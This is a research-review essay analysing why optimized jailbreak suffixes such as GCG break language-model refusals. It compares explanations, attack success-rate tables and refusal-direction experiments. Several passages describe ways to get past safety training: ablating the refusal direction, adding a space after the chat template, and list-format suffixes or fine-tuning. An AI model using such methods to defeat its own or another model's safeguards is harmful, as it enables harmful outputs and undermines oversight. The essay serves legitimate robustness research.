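The most detailed evidence comes from Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*. They took 800 target sentences and used GCG to look for a gibberish prompt that would make a model output each one word for word. The gibberish was the whole message, with no request in front of it. A quarter of the targets were opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, a quarter were news headlines, a quarter came from corporate emails, and the remaining 200 were harmful strings from AdvBench, such as threats and slurs. The models were Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, in two sizes each. A prompt succeeded if the model's output contained the exact target:

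| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

The harmful strings were the easiest to produce on every model. With 200 targets per column, the six-point gap between harmful strings and Wikipedia on Vicuna-13B could be chance, but the other gaps are less likely to be.

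The optimized prompts were about as improbable as random tokens. On Llama-2-7B, their average log-perplexity was 11.73, compared with 11.56 for random tokens and 4.10 for natural prompts. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical token in an optimized prompt was about 2,000 times less probable than one in a natural prompt. A model that gave each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens equal probability would score 10.4, so Llama-2 gave both the optimized prompts and the random tokens less probability than that model would.

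The optimized prompts had some structure, though. Those aimed at Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki", although the word never appeared in the targets, and those aimed at headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". About a tenth of an average prompt's tokens came from its target sentence, but prompts with more of these tokens weren't significantly more successful. Cherepanova and Zou also estimated conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a token given the token before it. It was 13.08 for the optimized prompts, 13.35 for random strings and 12.06 for natural prompts, so the optimized prompts were slightly more ordered than random strings.

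They were also very fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Shuffling four tokens broke over 95%. Removing the punctuation broke 97% of the prompts that worked on Llama-2. This is some evidence against the idea that the prompts work because they are strange, since a prompt that has lost one token is still about as strange as before.

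Jailbreak suffixes may tolerate changes somewhat better, since they don't have to force one exact sentence. *Mask-GCG* (2025) tested which suffix tokens could be removed and found that about 83% had a high impact. Removing 7.5% of the suffix on average lowered its perplexity by 24% without lowering the attack success rate. If suffixes worked because they were unfamiliar text, this drop in perplexity should have made them less effective.

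### Does safety training fail on gibberish?

Cherepanova and Zou conclude from the success rates that alignment may be missing for out-of-distribution prompts. They reason that if safety training covered such prompts, harmful sentences should be harder to produce than harmless ones.

Cherepanova and Zou's own data suggest another reason why the harmful sentences were easy to elicit. The success rate was higher for datasets whose sentences were more predictable to the models, and the harmful strings and the Wikipedia sentences were the most predictable of the four. For random strings of tokens, it was below 3%. On Llama-2-7B, 71% of attempts succeeded for targets of up to ten tokens, but fewer than 10% did for targets of more than 22. So the harmful strings might have been easy because they are short, ordinary English. But a correlation across four datasets is weak evidence, and Cherepanova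 and Zou found no clear trend when they compared individual sentences. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations. A fair test would match harmful and harmless targets for length and predictability, or compare the same targets on a model before and after its safety training.

They ran something close to that second comparison, but on forgetting instead of safety. They used a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. On 60 target sentences about the books, gibberish prompts succeeded 36% of the time with this model and 66% with the original. Evidently, training that makes particular content less likely can still have an effect when the prompt is gibberish. Llama-2's safety training doesn't seem to have made harmful sentences less likely in this way, as one would expect if it mostly taught the model how to respond to requests.

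A less noticed result in the paper supports their conclusion better than the success rates do. For each target they also wrote a readable prompt, which asked the model to repeat the sentence, and compared how unexpected the target was after each kind of prompt. On Llama-2-7B, the average log-perplexity of the target was:

| Source of the target | After the readable prompt | After the optimized prompt |
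|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| News headlines | 1.92 | 0.82 |
| Emails | 2.30 | 1.02 |
| Harmful strings | 2.50 | 0.48 |

The harmful strings were the least likely of the four after the readable prompt, presumably because Llama-2 tended to refuse to repeat them, but the most likely after the gibberish. Llama-2-13B showed the same reversal. Predictability alone doesn't explain this, since it should have made the harmful strings easy to repeat too. On Vicuna, whose refusals are weaker, the readable prompt nearly always worked better than the gibberish, and the harmful strings weren't the least likely after the readable prompt.

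So safety training does seem to have acted on the readable prompt and not on the gibberish. But the readable prompt contained the harmful sentence, while the gibberish contained at most scraps of it. In this respect the optimized prompts resemble Base64 rather than an adversarial suffix, so the reversal can't show that refusal would also fail when gibberish follows a harmful request in plain English.

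This view also doesn't explain why gibberish can control a model's output when there is nothing to refuse. GCG could make Vicuna-7B recite two thirds of the Wikipedia sentences, and safety training doesn't stop a model from writing a sentence about a footballer. A gap in safety training might explain why the model fails to resist this control, but something else must produce the control.

### Random strings

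Being unfamiliar isn't enough to make a suffix work. Random strings of the same length are just as improbable as optimized ones but don't have the same effect, so the attacker has to search for a suffix that works. When Cherepanova and Zou gave the models random tokens, the typical reply was that the message made no sense.

Optimized and random gibberish also produce different internal states in the model. Cherepanova and Zou recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt and projected these states onto a two-dimensional map, which tends to place similar states near each other. On Llama-2, the optimized, random and natural prompts formed three separate clusters. On Vicuna, the optimized prompts lay between the other two. Prompts from the older AutoPrompt method fell in the same cluster as GCG's, even though AutoPrompt succeeded only 15% of the time on Wikipedia sentences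 and GCG succeeded 40% of the time, so the cluster isn't specific to one search method. Maps of this kind can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but if the model processed all gibberish the same way, optimized and random prompts shouldn't form separate clusters.

None of those prompts included a harmful request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) ran the control with 128 harmful requests that a small chat model, Qwen 1.8B, refused. The researchers ran each request alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a fresh random string of the same length. They measured activity along the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Activity along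 the refusal direction was very high for the bare requests and stayed high with the random strings, but with the adversarial suffix it dropped to about the level of harmless requests.

This is the most direct evidence that strangeness alone is not enough, because the request and the length of the added text were the same in both cases. It covers only one model and one suffix, a limit stated in the paper. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* supports the same conclusion with 100 suffixes on another model, Gemma-2-2B. It measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the model's state just before the reply, and GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as random strings or irrelevant facts.

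Random strings aren't completely harmless, however. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, made 25 randomly altered versions of each of 450 harmful requests and counted a request as successful when the share of compliant replies to its versions passed a set threshold. Some versions had a random string added at the start, at the end or in the middle, and others had single characters changed, inserted or deleted throughout. Changing characters raised the success rate by at least ten percentage points on nearly every model. Adding a string raised it less, in some cases less than half as much.

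Vega and colleagues suspect that scattered typos work better because they break the request itself into unusual tokens, which takes it outside the safety training data while keeping its meaning. *Adversarial Tokenization* would then be exploiting the same weakness. So unfamiliarity can weaken refusal, and seems to do so most when it affects the request. Random characters do comparatively little at the end, where a suffix goes, and GCG's success rates in 2023 were far higher than any improvement that 25 random tries gave over the unaltered request.

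### Unfamiliarity as a precondition

Someone who favors this view can accept all of that and still make the weaker claim that safety training determines how a model responds to readable requests but not to unreadable text, so its responses to such text vary from string to string. Most strings leave the refusal in place or confuse the model, but a few happen to switch the refusal off, and GCG is a way to find those few.

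The random strings show that, on average, the model is unlikely to comply when the text is unfamiliar. The weaker claim is about the exceptions, and a small random sample provides hardly any evidence about those. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ strings of ten tokens. If one in every $10^{30}$ of them defeated refusal, random testing would almost certainly never find one, but there would still be $10^{15}$ for a guided search to find. These strings would be the textual counterpart of the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues proposed for images.

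The weaker claim explains why there are gaps in safety training, but not why a particular string exploits one or why one suffix should work on many different requests. To explain what distinguishes that string from other gibberish, this view needs an idea from a rival view, for example that the string makes the opening likely or that its tokens mean something to the model.

The weaker version still implies, like the stronger one, that readable suffixes should do poorly. It also implies that training a model on gibberish suffixes should protect it even against ones it never saw. Vega and colleagues have some evidence on this second prediction. They tested a version of Zephyr, an open chatbot, that had gone through extra training against GCG suffixes of a fixed length. This version also resisted random suffixes better than the original did, and its resistance increased with suffix length, even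 somewhat beyond the length used in training.

This result supports the claim that the original safety training didn't cover unfamiliar strings, but it doesn't show that covering them restores the normal refusal. The same model also refused more harmless questions when a random string followed them, often in the exact words of the refusal from its extra training. It had apparently learned to treat gibberish as a cue to refuse. A model that had learned to respond only to the request would have answered the harmless questions.

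### Direct tests of mismatched generalization

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study mismatched generalization directly, but with jailbreaks other than suffixes. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) examines whether out-of-distribution jailbreaks exceed what a refusal-trained model can handle, or whether the model learned enough about safety in pretraining but fails to use it. This question also matters for suffixes. The paper's four out-of-distribution attacks were jailbreak prompts like those shared online, a cipher, requests rephrased in the past tense, and persuasion. All four reword the request or surround it with readable text.

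*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies harmful prompts that break off partway, so the model tends to complete them. Safety tuning on three kinds of incomplete prompt failed to protect a model against most other kinds and made it more vulnerable to them. The paper concludes that the model had learned surface patterns. If safety training generalizes this poorly between kinds of readable text, it is unlikely to generalize well to gibberish, but this is an inference from a related case.

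Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, present their results as empirical support for mismatched generalization. They attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with prompts that combined up to three tricks: a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert role, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. The table alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and all three together succeeded 71.4% of the time. They argue that the model had learned to handle each trick but not the combination. The test used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, and the two success rates equal one seventh and five sevenths, the same as the share of categories in which the attack succeeded, so the measurement may be less precise than it looks. The tricks also give the model instructions and reasons to comply, so competing objectives explain the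 results at least as well. The paper mentions GCG only as background.

None of the three tested an optimized suffix. Wei and colleagues warned that larger models might suffer more from mismatched generalization, because their abilities would spread further beyond what safety training covers. Suffix results are only roughly comparable, but they seem to show the opposite trend. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that larger models resisted better, and in Cherepanova and Zou's experiment gibberish prompts elicited the target text from Llama-2-13B less often than from Llama-2-7B. That drop was just as clear for headlines and emails as for harmful strings, so it probably has little to do with safety training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) argue from how jailbreaks carry over between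 models that a failure to generalize can't be the whole explanation.

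## The view that suffixes exploit non-robust features

Neither forced openings nor unfamiliar text explains why a particular string defeats refusal when a random string of the same length doesn't. The third view is that the search succeeds by combining tokens that match patterns the model learned in training but people don't notice. Researchers have tested this idea far more directly on images than on suffixes.

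*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial images exist because classifiers learn their task well. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it uses any pattern that helps, whether or not a person would recognize it. A faint texture that predicts the label "cat" as well as ears do is just as useful to the classifier. An attacker who alters the texture changes the classifier's answer, while a person still sees the same cat.

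### Useful features and robust features

Take a task with two classes, so that the label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it stays correlated with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from a set of allowed changes $\Delta(x)$:

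$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful feature is non-robust if this worst-case value falls below zero. The attacker can then make the feature point to the wrong class.

Suppose two features each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, and each matches the label in 90% of images. Both have a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One feature tracks the shape of the ears. Small changes to the pixels can reduce its matches to 80% of images, so its worst-case usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and it is robust. The other tracks a faint texture, which an attacker can reverse so often that it matches the label in only 20% of images. Its worst-case usefulness is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Nothing in ordinary training favors the ears over the texture, because both are equally useful on unaltered images.

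### Learning from mislabelled images

To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They slightly altered each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that an ordinary classifier put it in a chosen class, and then relabelled it with that class. For example, a dog that was now classified as a cat went into the new training set as a cat. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

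One version assigned each image a new class at random. The other used a fixed rule, such as moving every class to the next one on the list, so the visible content of the images always pointed to the wrong class. Both versions were repeated on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
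| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, and a classifier that had learned the fixed rule from the visible content would score close to zero. The alterations must therefore have carried information that also holds for normal images. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the alterations contained non-robust features of the new class.

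Other researchers questioned how much of the accuracy comes from non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the alterations also contain faint traces of robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. Leakage is a less likely explanation for the fixed-rule version, where the robust features favor the wrong class. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too did well on correctly labelled ones. He argues that the original experiment is a special case of learning from a model's errors. If so, training on images paired with those errors may pass on some of what the first model had learned, and the experiment is weaker evidence about what the alterations contain.

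Ilyas and colleagues also built images meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on them produced a classifier with some resistance to attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced both results, but the resistance was slight. At a common attack strength, their classifier got 2.0% of images right, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly on adversarial images. There is therefore better evidence that non-robust features exist than that removing them would remove the weakness.

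### Adversarial images without useful features

Some adversarial images don't contain such features at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained ten extra classifiers on the same data as the one he wanted to attack. He then searched for an altered image $x'$ that the target classifier $f$ would put in the wrong class $t$ while the extra classifiers $f_i$ still gave the correct label $y$. The search minimized

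$$L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x', y)\right]$$

where $L$ is the classification loss. Any pattern that all the classifiers had learned would raise the second term, so the search had to exploit quirks of the target alone. With this method and a standard attack, Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10:

| Measure | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the target classifier | 99.9% | 99.3% |
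| Success on a newly trained classifier | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy on normal images after training on the altered ones | 33.2% | 2.8% |

His images fooled the target model just as well, but they didn't transfer to other models, and a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful from the perturbations. It learned the visible content instead, and predicted the shifted label for 70.8% of normal images.

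Nakkiran also built a task that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The classifier had to distinguish nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, and a tenth of the training labels were wrong. A simple rule can solve this task and withstand very large changes to the images. But when a network was trained until it had memorized the wrong labels, a tiny alteration changed its output on almost every test image.

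He also calls Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features "vacuous" because every dataset has features that meet it. For each robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data and differs only on altered inputs.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that both types of adversarial image exist and say they never claimed that features explain every case. They point out that a new classifier learned nothing from the images that failed to transfer, as their theory predicts. They had already found a related pattern across five network designs, in which the designs that learned most from images altered to fool one network were also fooled most often by such images.

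Which type an attacker finds seems to depend on the search. Crawford and colleagues compared the attacked classifier with copies trained from different random starting points. Many of the smallest successful alterations fooled only the attacked classifier, but most alterations above a certain size also changed the copies' outputs. Crawford and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks favor features, probably because predictive features affect the loss most. GCG also uses gradients, which gives some reason to expect features in suffixes, though it chooses among whole tokens and checks the actual loss.

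A further test by Crawford and colleagues suggests the opposite. They randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recolored adversarial images. Images from a standard attack kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while 86% of the images built not to transfer went back to the correct one. By this standard, the gibberish prompts of Cherepanova and Zou look more like quirks of one model, since changing a single token broke most of them. But the comparison is loose, because the image classifiers had been trained on flipped and cropped images, while language models get no comparable training to ignore a missing token. The prompts also had to produce one exact sentence.

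### What the theory predicts for a chatbot

The image theory needs some translation before it applies to refusals. One way is to treat refusal as a classification:

| Part of the theory | For an image classifier | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The class of the image | Whether the model should answer the request or refuse it |
| Perturbation | A small change to the pixels | The adversarial suffix |
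| Feature | A pattern in the image that helps predict the class | A pattern in the text that helps predict whether to answer |

Let $y$ be $+1$ for a request that the model should answer and $-1$ for one that it should refuse. If $x \oplus s$ is the request $x$ followed by a suffix $s$ from a set of allowed strings $S$, a useful feature is non-robust when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{s \in S} y \cdot f(x \oplus s)\right] < 0$$

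If harmless requests in the safety training data often came with code and harmful ones almost never did, the model might learn to treat code as a sign that it should answer. A few scraps of code after a harmful request would then weaken the refusal. This example is invented, but GCG suffixes do often contain scraps of code.

Text classification provides a real case of this kind. Wallace and colleagues searched for trigger words and found that "nobody" made a model predict contradictions almost everywhere. When they ranked words in the training data by how much more often each occurred with a given label than chance would predict, "nobody" came first for contradictions. They then took other high-ranking words directly from the data, without a search. Adding one of these, "no", to sentences that did follow from the ones before them cut one model's accuracy on them from about 89% to 2.26%. *Unpacking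 the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) confirms the correlation and reports that extra training on data in which the triggers occurred equally often with every label made the model more resistant.

But simple correlations mostly failed to explain another set of triggers that Wallace and colleagues found, which made reading-comprehension models give a chosen false answer. Some of the trigger words never occurred near answers of the relevant type in the training data. Triggers built from the most strongly correlated words did only slightly better than inserting the false answer alone.

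One of the theory's two main predictions is that a suffix should transfer to other models that learned similar features, as some of Zou and colleagues' suffixes did.

The other is that a model should be able to learn from altered requests with the wrong labels. An experimenter could take harmful requests, add suffixes that make a safety-trained model answer, and label them "answer". They would also take harmless requests, add suffixes that make the model refuse, and label them "refuse". They would then train a new model on these examples and test it on ordinary requests without suffixes. If the suffixes contain features of ordinary requests, the new model should tend to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, even though every training example seems to teach the opposite. If the suffixes exploit quirks of the first model, the new model should learn the reversed rule, as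 Nakkiran's classifier did. The two best-known attempts to extend the theory to language models did not run this experiment.

### Answer formats that break refusals

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, proposed that adversarial suffixes may be features strong enough to dominate a model's behavior. They began with features unrelated to harm. They had a model rewrite its answers to harmless requests as either poems or numbered points, and filtered out anything harmful. For each format, they then searched for one suffix that would make a chatbot answer any request in that format.

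They tested each suffix on new harmless requests, to see whether it imposed the format, and on the harmful requests in AdvBench, to see whether it broke refusals:

| Suffix made of tokens | Format imposed, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Format imposed, Mistral-7B | Attack success, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 88.4% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Structure (numbered points) | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |

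GPT-4-turbo scored both measures. The structure suffix broke about two thirds of Llama-2's refusals, even though the search for it used no harmful requests or answers.

The poem suffix imposed its format on Llama-2 as well as the structure suffix did, but it never produced a harmful answer. A strong feature is therefore not enough to defeat a well-trained refusal, and something about numbered points must matter, possibly how the reply begins. A list opens with "1.", which is unlike Llama-2's usual refusals, while a poem can easily begin with an apology. If so, the structure suffix is an example of a forced opening, with "1." in place of "Sure".

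The fine-tuning results of Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the format causes much of the effect. After training on the numbered answers, GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 72.7% of harmful requests, compared with 4.9% after training on the poems and 0.5% after training on ordinary harmless answers. None of these requests had a suffix, so the difference between the formats can't depend on strange tokens in the prompt.

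Zhao and colleagues also searched for suffixes using harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then added the successful ones to harmless requests to see whether the replies had anything in common. One suffix broke 77.8% of Llama-2's refusals and also produced bullet points for 78.6% of harmless requests. Two others were lists of numbers used inside the model in place of real tokens. One led to replies written like programs in the old programming language BASIC, and the other to replies full of repeated phrases. Each of these two styles appeared in roughly 54–63% of replies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the bullet points come from the training answers, since harmful answers often consist of step-by-step instructions.

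They also measured a suffix's influence on the model's internal state just before the reply. In their example for GCG suffixes tuned to single requests, the state for the request and suffix together had a correlation of 0.73 with the state for the suffix alone and 0.57 with the state for the request alone. With a row of exclamation marks as the suffix, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.99. An effective suffix evidently influences the model strongly, but this is consistent with all three explanations.

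None of this shows that suffixes exploit non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. They use "features" to mean patterns in the input that help predict the correct label, and the non-robust ones look like noise to a person. A numbered list, by contrast, is a property of the output that anyone can recognize. In their discussion of limitations, Zhao and colleagues describe the features they studied as robust and leave open whether suffixes also contain non-robust ones.

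The evidence from harmful data is also selective. Zhao and colleagues looked for visible styles in their successful suffixes and found several, but they acknowledge that some suffixes had none. They write that those suffixes may contain no feature, or one that people fail to recognize. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a visible style counts as support but its absence doesn't count against it. It would help to know how often unsuccessful suffixes impose a style. If they do so equally often, the styles may have little to do with breaking refusals.

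The two kinds of feature may be connected. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features in images respond to small patterns that look meaningless by themselves but are entangled with patterns people can recognize. Tokens that look like gibberish might likewise come from text that usually precedes a numbered list. To support this, researchers would need to find those tokens, or combinations of them, in the training data next to requests for lists, as Wallace and colleagues found "nobody" next to contradictions.

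### Training on unnatural text

Duan, Zhao and colleagues, including Kolter, came closer to the relabelling experiment in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) because they trained models on gibberish. To make the gibberish, they shuffled the words of a readable text, inserted special characters, and then used a search similar to GCG to find a string from which two small chatbots could reconstruct the original. The resulting strings look like noise, with words from the original scattered among code and punctuation.

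Models that played no part in the search could also use these strings. Five of them correctly answered an average of 80% of questions about short invented facts when the facts were in unnatural text, compared with 98% for the readable text and 54% for the shuffled text the search started from. On simple arithmetic problems, the averages were 54% for the unnatural text, 88% for the readable text and 27% for the shuffled text. The shuffled text contained all the original words, so the search must have added something that made the meaning easier to recover.

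For the training experiment, Duan and colleagues took 1,000 instructions with high-quality answers and replaced each instruction with an unnatural version. The answers stayed readable. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on these pairs and compared them with models fine-tuned on the readable instructions. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the answers of the models trained on unnatural text 49.7% of the time on average, so the two were about equally good. Duan and colleagues also trained models on the same answers with random tokens as instructions, or with no instructions at all. The overall scores on MixEval, a collection of standard test questions, were:

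| Pretrained model | Readable instructions | Unnatural instructions | Random tokens | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7% | 54.7% | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.0% | 74.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |

Training with the unnatural instructions worked better than training with random tokens for all three models, so the models did learn from the instructions. But for the two smaller models, training without any instructions came within a few points, so they learned much of what the test measures from the answers alone.

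This does not fully reproduce the image experiment. Ilyas and colleagues gave their images labels that contradicted what a person would see, so a classifier could succeed only by learning from the alterations. Duan and colleagues paired each unnatural instruction with its correct answer, and the instruction still contained words from the original. A model could learn by picking out those words and guessing how they fit together. Their analysis suggests that models do roughly this, because removing an original word usually changed the model's internal state more than removing an added token.

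Another training set that Ilyas and colleagues made is a closer comparison. They started with an unrelated image that contained no visible trace of the target image, altered it until a classifier's internal representation of it matched that of the target, and gave it the target's label. Duan and colleagues came closest to this when they started their search without the original words and barred it from adding them. They got much worse results, but suggest that a better search might do more.

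In a separate test, models trained on arithmetic problems in unnatural text solved 31.8% of new problems in unnatural text, compared with 20.6% for models trained on readable problems. Unnatural text therefore seems to have regularities that a model can learn. But a non-robust feature has to help on ordinary data, and this test measured performance only on unnatural text.

Duan and colleagues show that a string can look meaningless to people and still carry information that several language models can use. This finding makes the non-robust features view more plausible, but it doesn't establish that jailbreak suffixes carry such information, or that the information is what weakens refusal.

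### Where the comparison with images is weak

An adversarial image looks unchanged to a person, but an adversarial suffix is visible. The two cases are still partly alike, because the harmful request remains readable and a person would still want the model to refuse. But the difference makes non-robust features harder to define for text. Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes the attacker may make, and for images those changes are too small to notice. If the attacker may add any short string, the allowed suffixes include "and answer in numbered points" and sentences that change what the user is asking for. Almost any feature that depends on the whole message would then be non-robust, and the label would explain very little. The definition could allow only strings that mean nothing to people, but then the theory would assume that suffixes are gibberish instead of explaining why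 they are.

Text is also discrete, so it doesn't fit the explanation Goodfellow and colleagues gave for images, in which tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up to a large effect. A suffix consists of a few tokens that the attacker chooses outright. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) propose a cause specific to discrete data. When the vocabulary is very large and the training set is limited, many words will correlate with a label by accident, and an attacker can use those words to change the classification. In their experiments, replacing about 10% of the words in restaurant and business reviews with words of similar meaning cut one classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%.

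An accidental correlation in the training data isn't a useful feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, because it doesn't hold in new data. But models trained on the same data can learn the same accidental correlations, so a suffix might transfer without exploiting any useful feature. Transfer was modest in the experiments by Kuleshov and colleagues, where reviews altered to fool one classifier lowered the accuracy of a different type of network from 94.2% to 85.2%. For images, Szegedy and colleagues found transfer even between networks trained on separate data, which shared accidental correlations can't explain. It is hard to run the same test on large language models because they learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

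Finally, a chatbot's task has no single correct label, unlike classifying a photograph of a dog. Many replies to a request are acceptable, and developers disagree about which requests a model should refuse. A feature is useful only in relation to a label. For a language model, that label could be at least two things, the next token in pretraining or the preferred response in fine-tuning, and a pattern could help with one and be useless for the other.

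Results on images suggest this is a serious problem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted robust features from a classifier trained on adversarial images and non-robust features from an ordinary one. They used each set to train models by four methods, three of which need no labels. On CIFAR-10, models trained on robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy of models trained on normal images under every method, while those trained on non-robust features kept only 31% under the worst one. Adversarial images made for one training method also transferred poorly to models trained by another.

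Pretraining a language model likewise needs no human labels, so findings about image classifiers may not carry over. Language models could still share non-robust features, since nearly all of them learn by predicting the next token, but researchers have to look for those features in language models directly.

The taxonomy by Peláez-González and colleagues groups optimized suffixes with adversarial images in its robustness category. The paper explains that training can produce very specific rules that fit the noise and biases in the data, so that a small change to the input can alter the output. A rule that fits a bias might be a non-robust feature, while one that fits noise is closer to Nakkiran's quirks, but the category doesn't distinguish the two. The category also includes attacks with readable suffixes and attacks that reword the request. The classification reflects how attackers search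 for these inputs and doesn't settle why they work.

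## What the suffix does beyond supplying the opening words

To test whether the suffix does more than supply an affirmative opening, researchers can prefill that opening and compare the model's replies with and without the suffix. They can also look inside the model to see what the suffix changes. Both kinds of experiment suggest that a successful suffix weakens refusal itself as well as supplying the opening.

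### How one token affects another

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in the list. The list at a given layer, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B, is called the token's activation. Activations are vectors, so they can be added, averaged and compared by direction.

Tokens affect one another only through attention. Every layer contains several attention heads, and each head lets a token collect information from itself and from the tokens before it. If $h_j$ is the activation of token $j$, the head adds to token $i$ the sum

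$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W h_j$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix that determines what information the head passes on, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$. For any one token, these attention weights add up to 1. Attention that goes to one part of the prompt is therefore lost to the rest.

Because of the condition $j \le i$, the suffix can't change the activations of the request, which comes before it. The model processes the words "Describe a teapot" the same way whatever follows them. The suffix can affect only what comes later, namely the template tokens that open the model's turn and then the reply.

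Those template tokens are a plausible place for a decision to refuse. They come right before the model's reply, and because they are the same in every conversation, their activations don't have to represent much content of their own. Two results mentioned earlier fit this idea. Adding a single space after the template was enough to make open models answer harmful requests, and adding an extra assistant turn partway through a harmful reply brought back refusals in Claude Sonnet 4.

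### The refusal direction

Andy Arditi and colleagues found a simple way to read and control this decision in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave a chat model a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, recorded the activation $h(x)$ at a template token after each request $x$, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

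This gives one candidate for each layer and token position. They kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests.

Let $\hat{r}$ be the same vector scaled to length 1. The activity of an activation $h$ along the refusal direction is the dot product $\hat{r}^\top h$. An experimenter can remove that activity or add to it while the model runs:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r}^\top h)\,\hat{r} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + \alpha \hat{r}$$

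where $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. Suppose activations had only two entries, with an average of (6, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be (5, 0). A new harmful request with the activation (7, 3) would have an activity of 7, and removing it would leave (0, 3). The second entry, which might represent the topic or the language, stays as it was.

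Removing or adding this one direction switched refusal off or on in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the activation directly. Others have since used the same method on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted a refusal direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by comparing prompts the models refused with prompts they answered, and checked it by steering the models toward and away from refusal. It read the activation at the last token of the prompt for Qwen3 and at the fifth from last for Llama.

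Treating refusal as a single direction is probably a simplification. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, summarizes later work that found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Measurements along one direction might therefore miss part of how a suffix suppresses refusal.

### Attention moves from the request to the suffix

Arditi and colleagues also investigated why an adversarial suffix lowers activity along the refusal direction and a random string doesn't. In Qwen 1.8B, they identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. When the prompt was only a harmful request, these heads attended mostly to the request. When the adversarial suffix was added, much of that attention moved to it, and the heads contributed far less to refusal. Random strings had no comparable effect.

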